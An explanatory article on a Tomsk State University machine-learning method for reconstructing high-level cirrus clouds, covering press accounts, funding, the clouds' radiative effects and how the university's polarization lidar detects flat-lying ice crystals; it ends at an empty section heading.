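# Tomsk State University's machine-learning method for reconstructing high-level clouds and the state of the atmosphere

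## What did Tomsk State University announce?

On 23 September 2026, Russian media reported that scientists at Tomsk State University, in western Siberia, had developed a machine-learning method for reconstructing the properties of high-level clouds. These are ice clouds in the upper troposphere, mainly cirrus, and usually lie above about 6 km. The university's Laboratory for Analysis of High Energy Physics Data combined ground-based laser soundings with satellite and balloon soundings and applied learning algorithms to the combined data. For weather data, the scientists used the years 2009 to 2023 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They hope the method will lead to more accurate forecasts, earlier warnings of dangerous cyclones and better environmental monitoring.

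Tatarstan's news agency, Tatar-inform (Татар-информ), published the fuller of two press accounts, *Ученые ТГУ создали метод изучения облаков верхнего яруса с помощью ИИ* (2026), relaying a story that the state agency TASS got from the university's press service. The other account, *Сибирские ученые нашли способ точнее предсказывать погоду* ("Siberian scientists have found a way to predict the weather more accurately"), is journalist Elizaveta Churilova's 28 September summary of a separate RIA Tomsk agency story for the Krasnoyarsk site Newslab. Despite her headline, Churilova writes in her first sentence that the scientists "are developing" a method, whereas Tatar-inform reports that they have already developed it.

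### The instruments and the terms

A lidar sends laser pulses into the air and measures the light scattered back from each height. The university's Tomsk lidar points straight up and has run since 2009. A radiosonde is a balloon-borne instrument that measures temperature, humidity, pressure and wind as it rises. Nobody launches radiosondes regularly from Tomsk. The nearest stations, at Kolpashevo and Novosibirsk, are 200 to 230 km away and supply data every twelve hours, according to *Effect of Scattered Solar Radiation on the Informativeness of Polarization Lidar Studies* (Samokhvalov, Bryukhanov and colleagues, 2024), a preprint from the same university.

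A reanalysis can fill that gap in the balloon record. Its makers run a forecast model over past dates and keep correcting it with observations from the time, taken by satellites, balloons, ships, aircraft and ground stations. This gives them a weather value for every point on a grid. The ERA5 reanalysis has hourly values on a grid of about 31 km, so it provides a vertical profile of the air above Tomsk for any hour when the lidar was running.

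Two kinds of learning program, neural networks and random forests, come up repeatedly. A neural network consists of layers of simple arithmetic units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them until the outputs come close to known examples. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions trained on a random part of the data. Both can fit the examples they have seen very closely and do badly on anything else, so researchers keep some cases out of training and judge a program's usefulness by its error on those. Samokhvalov and colleagues, who used random forests, set aside 65 observations made between February 2020 and September 2023 for this test.

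### Reconstruction, compression and forecasting

The press accounts conflate reconstructing clouds, compressing weather data and forecasting the state of the atmosphere, but a method that does one of these well may not do the others well.

Reconstruction means working out a cloud's properties, such as its height, its thickness and the orientation of its ice crystals, from data that do not contain them directly. In the preprint, Samokhvalov and colleagues trained models to predict what the lidar would measure from up to 65 numbers per case, covering five weather quantities at 13 heights. The models returned three elements of the backscattering phase matrix, a 4 × 4 table of numbers that describes how a cloud changes the polarization of the light it scatters back. Neither press account lists the cloud parameters that the new method reconstructs, and it is unclear whether the calculation starts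 from the lidar signal, the weather or both.

The word "prediction" can mislead here, because in machine learning it means computing any value the model has not seen, not necessarily a future one. In the preprint, the weather data and the lidar measurement are from the same place and time, so even a flawless model of this kind might not be able to forecast anything.

The press accounts give the most detail about how the team compressed the weather data. According to Татар-информ, the scientists found it ineffective to train neural networks directly on the raw data, because a model has to account for how temperature, humidity, pressure and wind are related at different heights. They therefore converted ERA5 into embeddings, short lists of numbers that preserve the main structure of a much larger dataset. The university held a student competition to find a good way to do this, and the winner,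 a master's student named Roman Ostanin, has since joined the team. The only performance claim in either account is that his network showed the highest accuracy and the best embeddings. That claim compares the quality of his compressed weather data with that of the other contest entries, and doesn't yet show how well the method can reconstruct clouds or forecast rain.

Forecasting would also require a step that predicts the atmosphere hours or days ahead from its current state. Чурилова describes the whole project as a method of forecasting the state of the atmosphere, but neither her article nor the Tatarstan agency's version describes this step or gives a lead time, a list of forecast quantities or a region. Compressed weather data might feed a cloud model, which might in turn improve a forecast, but this is a guess about the scientists' intentions. The link from clouds to forecasts is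 the part of this chain with the least published support.

The jobs also differ in how much training data is available. ERA5 holds about 131,000 hourly states of the atmosphere for 2009 to 2023, and a network that only learns to compress weather could in principle train on all of them. A network that learns about clouds from the lidar is limited to the times when the lidar was running. The university's database holds 2,698 measurement series, each usually 16 minutes and 40 seconds long, for a total of roughly 750 hours. Those hours are not a random sample of Siberian weather, because the operators measure only when there is no low cloud, precipitation or gusty wind.

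The count of series comes from Tomsk State University's *Сведения о выполненных работах и полученных научных результатах*, a progress report on a Russian Science Foundation grant for the year to June 2025. According to the report, by mid-2025 the group had a method that combined lidar, satellite, balloon and reanalysis data, which the September news describes in almost the same words. The main result was that precise local lidar measurements can be matched with the much coarser satellite and reanalysis data. The group had yet to build the tools it planned for predicting the formation and characteristics of high-level clouds, and the winning student is still refining his network for practical use. This probably explains why one journalist wrote "developed", which fits the combining of the data, and another wrote "are developing", which fits the rest.

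### What the method is for

The Tomsk group's most modest aim is scientific. It wants to supply some of the precise data that researchers lack on how high-level clouds affect climate and global warming when the air is polluted. Accounts differ on the practical aims. Татар-информ mentions weather forecasts, earlier warnings of dangerous cyclones and the environmental situation in the regions, while Чурилова mentions daily forecasts and environmental monitoring but not cyclones.

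Cyclones are relevant because cirrus commonly spreads across the sky ahead of a warm front, the boundary where a cyclone's warm air rides up over colder air. Pustovalov, a member of the group, included a typical example of this cloud development in slides for a talk in March 2026 (Пустовалов, 2026). The group's progress report to the foundation also describes a way of locating fronts from the rate at which temperature changes with height, using a third-degree polynomial to fit the curve. Finding a front in a temperature profile is useful, but it falls short of warning a town about a cyclone sooner than the weather service does, which a later section discusses.

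The environmental aim appeared earlier, in Tomsk State University's *Сведения о выполненных работах*, which covers the last year of an earlier grant, to June 2024. It lists possible uses of the group's results, including detecting non-spherical aerosol particles in the air and checking industrial plants' aerosol emissions for state inspectors. It also mentions agriculture, where better forecasts would help farmers plan, and the transmission of information and energy through the atmosphere by light, which clouds of horizontally oriented crystals might disturb. These are applications of lidar and cloud data in general, and a network that compresses reanalysis data seems unlikely to detect factory emissions by itself.

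### The money and the prize

According to Чурилова, the project is supported by the Russian Science Foundation and by a "megagrant", a large multi-year award from the Russian government for a laboratory under a leading scientist. She gives no grant numbers. megagrant.ru's *High Energy Physics Data Analysis Laboratory* lists the laboratory's contract as 075-15-2024-667, with a term from 2024 to 2028. Samokhvalov and colleagues acknowledge a government grant under an agreement with the same number, dated 23 August 2024, so the megagrant paid for part of the research in the preprint. Russian Science Foundation grant 24-72-10127 paid for the other part. Its title describes forecasting high-level clouds from ground and satellite soundings with machine learning. This is very likely the foundation's grant mentioned in the September news, though only the subject connects them.

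The laboratory specialises in high-energy physics, and most of its megagrant has nothing to do with clouds. The grant pays for a support centre for Russian users of Geant4, a toolkit for simulating how particles pass through matter, and for electronics for a detector at the NICA collider. The project's leader, according to Tomsk State University's *Information about the scientific laboratory*, is Vladimir Ivanchenko, whose field is elementary particles. But particle physicists are used to searching very large data sets for faint patterns, and one of the contract's objectives is to apply their methods in other fields, including meteorology, sociology, economics, linguistics, medicine and space research. The planned outcomes include "more accurate weather forecasts and prediction of climate anomalies". The hope in the September news closely resembles this planned outcome and should be read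 as an aim.

The project also reached the top five finalists for "Gravitatsiya" (Gravity), a prize for work in artificial intelligence and big data. This is weaker support than it sounds, because a jury's interest doesn't measure accuracy and because Tomsk State University is one of the prize's three organisers, together with the Presidential Academy and a consortium of universities that do research on big data. The 2026 round drew 243 applications, according to Tomsk State University's *The project of the graduate of the Institute of Economics and Management* (2026), an article about a winner that also has ties to the university, a system that monitors dairy cows for signs of illness. SPbSTU's *Стартовал прием заявок на премию в области ИИ и больших данных «Гравитация»* (2026), the call for entries published by a St Petersburg university, describes four tracks (data, algorithms, practice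 and potential), each with its own categories, and a ceremony planned for May 2026. Чурилова doesn't give the year or the category in which the project was a finalist. A place among five finalists in one category would mean less than a place among the best five of 243. If the round was that of 2026, a project still described as a "finalist" in late September had probably not won.

### What is missing, and why the older papers help

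Neither press account gives an accuracy figure for clouds or weather, describes the network's design, names a paper or reports a forecast trial. Both accounts are second-hand, so they may have left out details that the university provided. To evaluate the reconstruction, a meteorologist would need its error on test data and that of a simple baseline, such as always guessing the average. Evaluating a forecasting method would also require a trial on dates after the training period, with the results compared to forecasts that weather services already issue.

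In their absence, the best evidence is what the same people have published since 2022, which is closely connected to the announced work. Maxim Penzin, the only researcher Татар-информ quotes on the work, organised the student competition. He also co-wrote the 2024 preprint, for which he helped devise the study and write the machine-learning software. IAO's *Artificial neural networks for determining the empirical relationship between meteorological parameters* (2024), a notice from an atmospheric optics institute in Tomsk, lists him as second of ten authors on a paper about the same problem, inferring cloud characteristics from weather data. The ERA5 archive in the announcement and the group's main survey of its lidar measurements both cover 2009 to 2023. The student competition also followed an earlier contest on machine learning in atmospheric optics, held in the 2023–24 grant year, for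 which the group supplied its own labelled database.

*Integration of lidar and meteorological data for a comprehensive study* (2025), which Penzin did not co-author, is the paper closest to the September method in its data. In it, Bryukhanov, Kuchinskaia and colleagues combined lidar measurements for 2009 to 2024, radiosonde and weather-station records, two reanalyses and data from MODIS, an imaging instrument on two NASA satellites. They acknowledge the same Russian Science Foundation grant. Pustovalov, one of the co-authors, reported in his talk that the group had processed more than 18,000 MODIS files, about 2.2 terabytes. His slides are on the server of the high-energy physics laboratory named in the announcement, which links the satellite work to that laboratory.

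However, the link is an inference, because no source states that the September 2026 method is the one in these papers or grew out of them. The preprint lists only the university as an affiliation, so it is linked to the laboratory through the megagrant, whose agreement dates from August 2024. For the older papers, the link rests on the same people, lidar and data. The competition's winning network is new, so the published error figures belong to other, mostly simpler models, and the new network may do better.

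The group's findings from 2023–24 raise doubt about how much improvement to expect. A prototype program estimated cloud properties from weather data, but Tomsk State University reported a dependence on the weather only for the height of the cloud's centre and three elements of the backscattering phase matrix. Errors for the other properties were large, and the choice of compression method made no difference. The group's remedy was more data, including more information about the surroundings of each measurement. A better embedding will not solve the problem if the weather data don't contain enough information about those properties.

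## Why are high-level clouds hard to represent in weather and climate models?

The ice crystals in high-level clouds cool the Earth by scattering sunlight back to space. The clouds also warm it by absorbing heat radiation from the ground and lower clouds and, because they are so cold, emitting much less to space. These two effects are large and nearly cancel, so small errors in how a model calculates each one can make its estimate of the net effect badly wrong.

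Scientists measure a cloud's effect by comparing the radiation entering the top of the atmosphere, minus what leaves, with and without the cloud. Wolf, Bellouin and Boucher (2023), in *Sensitivity of cirrus and contrail radiative effect*, cite global yearly averages for cirrus of −25.3 watts per square metre (W/m²) for sunlight and +30.7 W/m² for heat radiation, which an earlier team calculated from satellite observations and radiation calculations. Together these give a net warming of 5.4 W/m². Erfani and Mitchell (2026), in *Constraining a Radiative Transfer Model with Satellite Retrievals*, give a similar figure of about 5 W/m². If a model made these clouds reflect 10% too much sunlight, the sunlight figure would be off by 2.5 W/m² and nearly half of the net warming would disappear.

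Even the area that cirrus covers is uncertain. Erfani and Mitchell list global estimates from 17% to 35%. Instruments that rely on visible light easily miss the thinnest clouds, which probably explains some of the spread.

### What tips the balance

Height matters because higher clouds are colder. Ground at 15 °C emits about 390 W/m² of heat radiation. A cloud thick enough to absorb all of it would emit about 200 W/m² to space at −30 °C but only about 140 W/m² at −50 °C, so the colder cloud traps more heat. The real differences are smaller because most cirrus lets some of the heat through and gases in the air already absorb part of it.

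Optical thickness measures how strongly a cloud weakens a beam of light. At an optical thickness of 1, about 37% of the beam passes straight through. Very thin cirrus lets most sunlight through but still absorbs a significant share of the heat from below, so it usually has a warming effect. As the cloud thickens, its absorption of heat approaches a limit while its reflection of sunlight keeps growing, so a thick ice cloud can have a cooling effect during the day.

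At night, clouds have no sunlight to reflect, so only their warming effect remains. Siberian winters also shift the balance toward warming, because the nights are long and snow already reflects much of the sunlight that clouds would otherwise reflect. But ground at −20 °C emits only about 230 W/m², so clouds have less heat to trap.

Wolf and colleagues compared these influences in 283,500 simulations. They varied the sun's angle, the temperature and reflectivity of the ground, the thickness of any water cloud below, and the ice cloud's temperature, ice content, crystal size and crystal shape. Crystal size had the largest impact, followed by ice content. Crystal shape ranked last for both sunlight and heat radiation. The ranking depends on the ranges chosen, and they tried only three shapes and did not vary the crystals' orientation. Still, it suggests that getting crystal size right would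 improve a model more than getting shape right.

### How the ice forms

Crystal size depends partly on how the ice formed. When relative humidity over ice exceeds 100%, the air is supersaturated with respect to ice and existing crystals grow. Supersaturation alone is not enough to form new crystals, so the upper troposphere can stay supersaturated without any cloud.

Ice crystals in high-level clouds can form on solid particles, such as grains of mineral dust, at any temperature below 0 °C and at fairly modest supersaturation. They can also form when tiny liquid droplets freeze without such particles, which according to Erfani and Mitchell requires temperatures below −38 °C and a relative humidity over ice above 140 to 150%. Suitable particles are much scarcer than droplets, so clouds that form on particles usually have fewer, larger crystals and are optically thinner than clouds that form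 from freezing droplets. In the satellite data that Erfani and Mitchell use, particle-formed cirrus is more common in most regions and seasons. In winter outside the tropics, however, droplet-formed cirrus accounts for more than half of the total when clouds are weighted by optical thickness.

Small errors in humidity or temperature have large effects. At −50 °C, cooling the air by 1 °C raises its relative humidity over ice from 100% to about 113%, and cooling it by 3 °C is enough to reach the humidity range where droplets freeze. If the true humidity is 105% but a model has 95%, ice crystals that should grow will evaporate in the model. A reanalysis such as ERA5 can inherit such errors from its forecast model.

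The Tomsk group's records show that humidity readings can disagree badly with the clouds observed. *Evaluation of the Applicability of the ERA5 Reanalysis*, a 2022 preprint by Bryukhanov, Penzin and colleagues, compared the group's lidar measurements with data from the nearest balloon stations. Clouds with horizontally oriented crystals turned up most often at −60 to −50 °C and a relative humidity of 30 to 40%. Radiosonde reports normally give humidity relative to liquid water. Converting to ice raises the figure to roughly 50 to 70%, which is still dry enough that crystals should evaporate. However, the balloons rose far from the lidar and often hours earlier or later, their sensors may read too low in extreme cold, and some crystals may have fallen from moister air above. Whatever the cause, a program trained on these readings would learn to associate ice clouds with dry air.

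### What the effective radius leaves out

No global model can follow individual crystals, so modellers replace a whole population of them with one number, the effective radius. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026), which describes the forecast model that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run since May 2026, defines it as

r = 3V / 4A

where V is the total volume of the ice in a given volume of air and A is the total area of the shadow it casts. For a sphere, the formula returns the sphere's own radius. For anything else, it gives the radius of a sphere with the same ratio of volume to shadow. This is a sensible choice, because a forecast model calculates the mass of ice, while the effect on light depends mostly on the shadow.

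No single effective radius describes a flat ice crystal at every orientation and sun angle. A disc 100 micrometres (µm) across and 10 µm thick that tumbles at random casts an average shadow of about 4,700 µm² and has an effective radius of 12.5 µm. If the same disc lies flat under an overhead sun, its shadow grows to about 7,900 µm² and its effective radius falls to 7.5 µm, although its mass hasn't changed. With the sun 30° above the horizon, the flat disc casts about the same shadow as the tumbling one.

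ECMWF's model calculates the radius with a formula based on temperature and ice content, not from the crystals themselves, and applies a lower limit on the effective diameter that varies with latitude. At −50 °C, a cloud with 0.01 grams of ice per cubic metre gets a diameter of about 36 µm. With a tenth as much ice, the formula gives about 21 µm, but the lower limit at Tomsk's latitude is 25.5 µm, so the model uses that instead. Two clouds with the same temperature and ice content always get the same crystal size, even if one formed on dust and the other from freezing droplets. This is a serious loss because crystal size mattered so much in the simulations by Wolf and colleagues.

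Calculating reflection and absorption from crystal size adds further uncertainty. *Toward Transparency and Consistency* describes an open-source package for calculating the optical properties of clouds from particle size and shape. Replacing the existing optical scheme in a climate model from GFDL, an American government laboratory, with this package increased the sunlight reflected by ice clouds by 1.62 W/m², almost a third of the net warming of 5.4 W/m².

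### Do models really ignore the crystals?

Bryukhanov and colleagues write that existing models, including ECMWF's, do not account for the microstructure of high-level clouds (the shapes, sizes and orientations of the crystals). They add that using an effective radius lets modellers apply Mie theory, the exact solution for light scattered by a sphere, but that this crude simplification makes forecasts less accurate.

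ECMWF's model does estimate crystal size, though roughly, so the statement is too strong on that point. The remark about spheres doesn't fit ECMWF's treatment of ice either. According to the ECMWF documentation, the model uses Mie theory for aerosols, but for ice clouds it uses a scheme that the atmospheric scientist Qiang Fu developed for hexagonal crystals. The model also allows for ice supersaturation.

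The Tomsk group is right that the radiation scheme does not account for the orientation of ice crystals. The scheme calculates the optical properties of ice from its amount and effective radius, and combines cloud ice and snow into a single type. In LMD's *radiation_ice_optics_fu.F90*, a French climate laboratory's copy of the Fu scheme, the routine for heat radiation also takes only the amount of ice in the column and the effective radius as cloud inputs, so it cannot distinguish a cloud of flat-lying plates from a cloud of tumbling ones.

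The group gives no figure for how much accuracy forecasts lose as a result. The treatment of orientation is also only one of the simplifications in the same model, which treats snow as if it had the same optical properties as cloud ice and runs its full radiation calculation only once an hour on a coarser grid.

### Why orientation changes reflection

Plate-shaped ice crystals tend to fall with their broad faces level, and column-shaped crystals with their long axis horizontal. Forster, Weber and Mayer (2025) explain in *CrystalTrace* that the level faces act as mirrors, reflecting considerably more sunlight back to space than randomly oriented crystals do. Wu, Seifert and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of horizontally oriented ice crystals*, put the increase at up to about 40%.

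How much this matters globally depends on how common such clouds are. If a tenth of cirrus (an illustrative figure) reflected 40% more sunlight than a model assumed, the solar term would change by about 1 W/m², or nearly a fifth of the net warming. Forster and colleagues report that in one observing campaign 73% of halo displays, the rings and bright spots that ice crystals make around the sun, involved oriented crystals. This percentage can't be applied to all cirrus, because many cirrus clouds produce no halo.

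Modellers leave out crystal orientation largely because including it is computationally demanding. When crystals are randomly oriented, the scattering depends only on the angle between the incoming and outgoing light, so a short table is enough. When they are oriented, the table has to cover every combination of directions. Forster and colleagues calculate that it would be about ten million times larger at a resolution of one degree. Their program avoids the table by tracing light rays through individual crystals. Tracing ten million rays through one cloud took about 50 seconds on a single processor core, which is fast for research but far too slow for a global forecast.

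Modellers would also need to know when crystals lie flat, which they cannot learn from aircraft measurements. A research plane can collect crystals and record their size and shape, but drawing them into an instrument changes their natural orientation. Bryukhanov and colleagues therefore argue for polarization lidar, which observes the crystals from the ground without disturbing them. In their 2025 paper on combining lidar and weather data, they suggest using the results to refine the parameters of climate models. The most plausible route would be a statistical rule that estimates the likelihood of flat-lying crystals from the weather, which models already calculate.

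### Aircraft trails and air pollution

Aircraft also create ice clouds, called contrails, when water vapour in their exhaust condenses and freezes. A contrail vanishes within ten minutes in dry air, but in air that is cold and moist enough it can last up to a day and spread into a sheet that resembles natural cirrus. Wolf and colleagues cite estimates that contrails and the cirrus they form cover up to 6 to 10% of the sky over Europe. Whether a contrail warms or cools depends on the same conditions as for natural cirrus, and forecasting which contrails will last depends on the same uncertain humidity values.

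Bryukhanov and colleagues counted about 200 aircraft a day within 100 km of Tomsk before the pandemic, mostly at 6 to 7 km and 10 to 11 km, the heights where their lidar most often detected flat-lying crystals. Contrails may produce some of the clouds containing these crystals, or planes may simply fly where cirrus forms. The group considered it too early to say, because its flight records began only in August 2019 and traffic then fell by a third to a half for most of 2020. Satellites are of limited help because they usually cannot detect a contrail until one or two hours after the plane has passed.

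Particles from other sources can change ice clouds too, and even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Where droplets would otherwise freeze, a few added particles can make ice form earlier and leave a thinner cloud that traps less heat. Too many particles produce many small crystals and a thicker, longer-lasting cloud. Particles that drift into clear supersaturated air can also create new cirrus. Erfani and Mitchell cite evidence that particle-rich volcanic plumes can increase cirrus cover by about 20%.

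The best current estimates come from research on seeding cirrus to cool the climate. Erfani and Mitchell used satellite data on cirrus, mainly from the polar winter, to calculate the effect of seeding under two extreme assumptions. If the added particles completely replaced droplet freezing, seeding had a cooling effect of −0.9 W/m² at the top of the atmosphere, even after allowing for some new cirrus. If rising air still caused droplets to freeze and the particles only added new clouds, seeding had a warming effect of +1.1 W/m².

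These limits are for a hypothetical intervention and don't measure how Siberian smoke or industrial haze affects cirrus. In its account of the September announcement, Татар-информ mentions warming "under air pollution" but doesn't specify whether that means aircraft exhaust, smoke or industrial emissions. To separate the effect of pollution from that of the weather, the scientists would need to know how many particles were in the air at cloud height, and the agency mentions no such data.

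## How does the Tomsk lidar measure ice crystals in clouds?

The Tomsk lidar detects flat-lying ice crystals by their effect on the polarization of light, the direction in which the light's electric field vibrates. A flat-lying crystal reflects light like a mirror, which keeps the light polarized. Light from tumbling crystals has mostly bounced around inside them at many angles, which partly scrambles its polarization.

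### One laser pulse

The laser emits ten pulses of green light a second, at a wavelength of 532 nanometres. Each pulse lasts 7 nanoseconds and carries up to 400 millijoules, or about 10¹⁸ photons. *Comparison of the Contrail Drift Parameters* (2024), another paper from the university, describes the light's path through the instrument. A prism gives the pulse a single polarization and a collimator narrows the beam. An optical unit then sets one of four polarization states, three linear and one circular. In linearly polarized light the field vibrates in a fixed plane, while in circularly polarized light it rotates. The beam is about 3 metres wide when it reaches a cloud at 10 km.

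The laser echo from a cloud about 10 kilometres up arrives after about 67 microseconds, and the delay gives the height. A telescope with a mirror half a metre across collects the light, and a filter blocks most of the daylight. A Wollaston prism splits the rest into two beams with perpendicular polarizations, and a separate detector counts the photons in each. The instrument sorts the counts into height steps of 37.5 to 150 metres and adds them up over 100 to 500 pulses to reduce the error.

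Light scattered back from air near the ground would overload the detectors, because this air is much denser and closer than the cloud. The group therefore put electro-optical shutters in front of the detectors to suppress light from the lowest 3 km. According to the 2022 preprint by Bryukhanov and colleagues, this keeps the readings accurate even in daylight at full pulse energy.

### Sixteen numbers from four polarizations

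The Stokes vector describes the polarization of light with four numbers, (I, Q, U, V). I is the total intensity. Q is the intensity of horizontally polarized light minus that of vertically polarized light, and U is the same difference for the two diagonal directions. V is the intensity of light whose electric field rotates one way minus that of light whose field rotates the other way. The backscattering phase matrix converts the Stokes vector of the outgoing pulse into that of the returning light.

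If the lidar sends horizontally polarized light, (1, 1, 0, 0), the returning Stokes vector is the sum of the matrix's first two columns. Vertically polarized light, (1, −1, 0, 0), returns the first column minus the second. Half the sum of these two results is the first column, and half the difference is the second. Diagonally polarized light, (1, 0, 1, 0), and circularly polarized light, (1, 0, 0, 1), then give the third and fourth columns after the first is subtracted. Since each returning Stokes vector has four components, four outgoing polarizations are enough to find all 16 elements.

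The detectors only count photons, so the receiver also has to switch between optical settings to obtain Q, U and V. Each measuring cycle therefore produces 16 height profiles of intensity, from which the group calculates the 16 elements at every height. Comparable lidars measure some of the elements and calculate the others from symmetry rules. Because the Tomsk lidar measures them all, the group can use the rules as a check. Samokhvalov and Kaul (2015), in *To the technique of determination of phase matrices of high-level clouds*, give one such rule:

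m11 − m22 + m33 − m44 = 0

If the measured elements break it, the cause is either measurement error or light that scattered more than once inside the cloud.

The lidar equation relates the signal to the cloud. Samokhvalov and colleagues use a form that includes polarization, which in slightly simplified notation is

P(z) s(z) = ½ c W₀ · (A / z²) · G(z) · M(z) s₀ · exp(−2τ(z))

P(z) is the power of the light received from height z, and s(z) is that light's Stokes vector divided by its intensity. On the right, c is the speed of light, W₀ is the pulse's energy and A is the telescope's effective collecting area. G(z) is a geometric factor for the overlap between the beam and the telescope's field of view, and is usually 1 at cloud heights. M(z) is the backscattering phase matrix, and s₀ is the outgoing pulse's Stokes vector, also divided by its intensity. τ(z) is the optical thickness of everything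 between the ground and height z, counted twice because the light travels up and back.

Because of the z² term, a cloud at 12 km returns a quarter as much light as the same cloud at 6 km. But height, pulse energy and telescope area affect all 16 signals equally, so they cancel in the ratios between signals. Dividing the matrix by its first element gives the normalized matrix, in which m11 is 1 and every other element lies between −1 and 1.

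The equation assumes that light of every polarization weakens equally as it passes through the cloud and that its polarization changes only when it scatters back. Samokhvalov and colleagues point out that these assumptions may fail in a medium with a preferred direction, such as a cloud of aligned crystals. The problem is small for a vertical beam if the crystals lie flat but point in all compass directions, because the cloud then has the same properties in every direction around the beam.

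### Telling flat crystals from tumbling ones

For randomly oriented crystals, the normalized matrix is zero except on its diagonal, which reads

(1, 1 − d, d − 1, 2d − 1)

where d measures depolarization and runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete for linearly polarized light). Hayman, Spuler and Morley (2014), in *Full Polarization Observations of Oriented Ice Crystals and Rain*, use this form for an American research lidar. It also follows from the general relations in Geier and Arienti (2014), *Detection of preferential particle orientation in the atmosphere*: for randomly oriented particles with a plane of symmetry, m33 = −m22 and m44 = 1 − 2m22. Setting m22 to 1 − d gives the diagonal above.

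When d is 0.5, m44 is 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, and when d is 0.7, m44 is 0.4. Both values of d are realistic for cirrus. Most lidar researchers report the linear depolarization ratio, d/(2 − d), which is 0.33 for the first value and 0.54 for the second, and clouds of tumbling crystals typically have ratios of 0.3 to 0.6. A perfectly mirror-like layer causes no depolarization, so d is 0 and m44 is −1. The sign is negative because a mirror reverses the rotation of circularly polarized light relative to its direction of travel. Geier and Arienti's matrix also gives −1 for spheres, which confirms the sign convention.

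Geier and Arienti recommend detecting aligned particles from the matrix's off-diagonal elements, most of which are zero when orientation is random. This doesn't work for flat-lying plates seen from directly below if they point in all compass directions, because their matrix then has the same form as that of tumbling crystals, but with a smaller d. The element m44 is more useful for these plates because, at least for particles with an axis of symmetry, it doesn't change when they rotate around the beam.

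The Tomsk group classifies part of a cloud as a specular area if it meets three conditions:

- The scattering ratio R is above 10. R is the backscatter from air and cloud together, divided by that from air alone, so the cloud must return more than nine times as much light as the air around it.
- The optical thickness τ is below 1.
- The matrix element m44 is below −0.4, which corresponds to d below 0.3.

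A cloud can pass this test even if most of its crystals don't lie flat. Suppose a share f of the returning light comes from mirror-like crystals and the rest from tumbling crystals with an m44 of 0. The mixture has an m44 of −f, so it passes once the mirror-like crystals supply more than 40% of the light. If a flat-lying crystal returned 100 times as much light as a tumbling one (an illustrative figure), fewer than 1% of the crystals could supply that share. The extra sunlight that a cloud reflects depends on how many of its crystals lie flat, so counting specular areas is a poor way to estimate their effect on climate.

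Water droplets are another possible source of error, because they are spheres and have an m44 near −1. The limit on optical thickness excludes most water clouds, but a thin layer of supercooled droplets might fall within it. Droplets can't stay liquid much below −38 °C, so this error is possible only in the lower, warmer clouds.

The matrix also doesn't directly give the size or shape of the crystals. In *Problem of data interpretation of laser polarization sensing of high-level clouds*, Samokhvalov and Bryukhanov describe a way to estimate them by comparing measured matrices with those calculated for ice crystals of a single size. But real clouds contain a mix of sizes, and different mixes can produce similar matrices.

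### Measuring a moving cloud

The lidar cannot record all 16 signals from the same crystals. In a wind of 30 metres per second, which is common at these heights, the cloud moves 3 metres between pulses, about the width of the beam. Before 2016, the group recorded the signals one after another and assumed that only the number of crystals changed during the measurement, not the mix of sizes, shapes and orientations. In that wind, if a 1,000-second run were divided equally among the 16 signals, each would have come from a different stretch of cloud almost 2 km long.

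In 2016 the group switched to parallel recording. The lidar now cycles continuously through its polarization settings and builds up all 16 signals over the same period. A full cycle takes as little as 2 seconds. The signals still come from different crystals, but each is an average over the same stretch of cloud.

The lidar's useful time resolution is 2 to 3 minutes, according to Bryukhanov, Kuchinskaia and colleagues (2024) in *Optical and geometrical characteristics of high-level clouds*. This is much coarser than the 2-second cycle because each cycle contains only 20 pulses, little more than one per signal. Bryukhanov and colleagues also argue that measurements from before and after 2016 can be combined in one dataset, citing a comparison of matrices from the two methods.

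Samokhvalov and Kaul tested in a simulation how much the second detector helps when a cloud changes during the measurement. They set m44 to −0.4, which is also the limit in the specular test, and steadily increased the cloud's density. With one detector, the approach described in *Polarization lidar operation for measuring backscatter phase matrices of oriented scatterers* (Hayman, Spuler and colleagues, 2012), single cycles gave values from about −0.8 to −0.3. With two, the values stayed between −0.43 and −0.35, because changes in the cloud's density affect both beams equally and cancel in the ratio between them. Even with two detectors, a cloud close to the limit could pass the test in one cycle and fail in the next, which is a good reason to average over minutes.

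Geier and Arienti objected more broadly that lidars measuring the full matrix combine signals from different moments, so their results are reliable only if the cloud is stable enough. They proposed a lidar with four detectors working simultaneously and no moving parts, which would measure only some combinations of the matrix elements. With a linearly polarized beam, it couldn't determine m44. Parallel recording at Tomsk greatly reduces the effect of slow changes in the cloud, but not the effect of changes within a cycle.

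### What the lidar has found

In the measurements with parallel recording from 2016 to 2020, Bryukhanov and colleagues found high-level clouds in 231 series and identified 81 specular areas. To estimate an area's size, they multiplied the time it took to pass over the lidar by the wind speed at its height. An area that took 10 minutes to pass in a wind of 25 metres per second would be 15 km long. The estimates ranged from 4 to 30 km, and only 2% were at the top of the range.

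These sizes are rough because the beam crosses each area along a single line, possibly near the edge, and the wind speeds come from the distant balloon stations. Large areas may also be missing, since a standard series covers 30 km of cloud in a wind of 30 metres per second, and measuring anything longer would require joining several series.

Almost all of the areas would fit inside one 31 km cell of the ERA5 weather data grid, and long lidar sessions showed that the same cloud can contain both specular and non-specular areas. A single set of ERA5 values for the cell therefore can't indicate which type is above the lidar. This limits how well any model could predict the matrix from such data.

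Specular areas were most common in two height ranges. The upper range is 10 to 11 km in both the preprint and the 2024 paper, but the lower range is 6 to 7 km in the preprint and 5 to 6 km in the 2024 paper. The most common temperatures, −60 to −50 °C, fit the upper range. In the standard atmosphere, a reference profile for middle latitudes, the air is at −50 to −56 °C at 10 to 11 km and about −24 to −30 °C at 6 to 7 km. Siberian winters are colder than this profile, but the most common temperatures probably still describe the higher clouds better than the lower ones.

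The group made the most measurements in spring, when suitable weather was most common, but found the most high-level clouds in winter and about 20% fewer in autumn. It found the most specular areas in autumn and the fewest in spring. The 2024 paper gives the share of clouds that were specular as about 30%. Dividing the 81 specular areas by the 231 series with clouds doesn't give this share, because one series can contain several areas. In summer, for example, the group counted more specular areas than series with clouds.

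Some of the clouds in the archive come from aircraft. The group identifies them by comparing flight tracks with the wind and calculating when a contrail should drift over the lidar. *Comparison of the Contrail Drift Parameters* describes one case, a layer at about 10.3 km on 6 February 2023. The group traced it to a Boeing 777 freighter that had passed about 30 km away roughly an hour earlier. The arrival times calculated from balloon and ERA5 winds were within 10 minutes of each other, close enough to match the contrail to a single lidar series. One case doesn't establish how often the method succeeds, particularly when several aircraft pass within a few minutes.

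### How many measurements are there?

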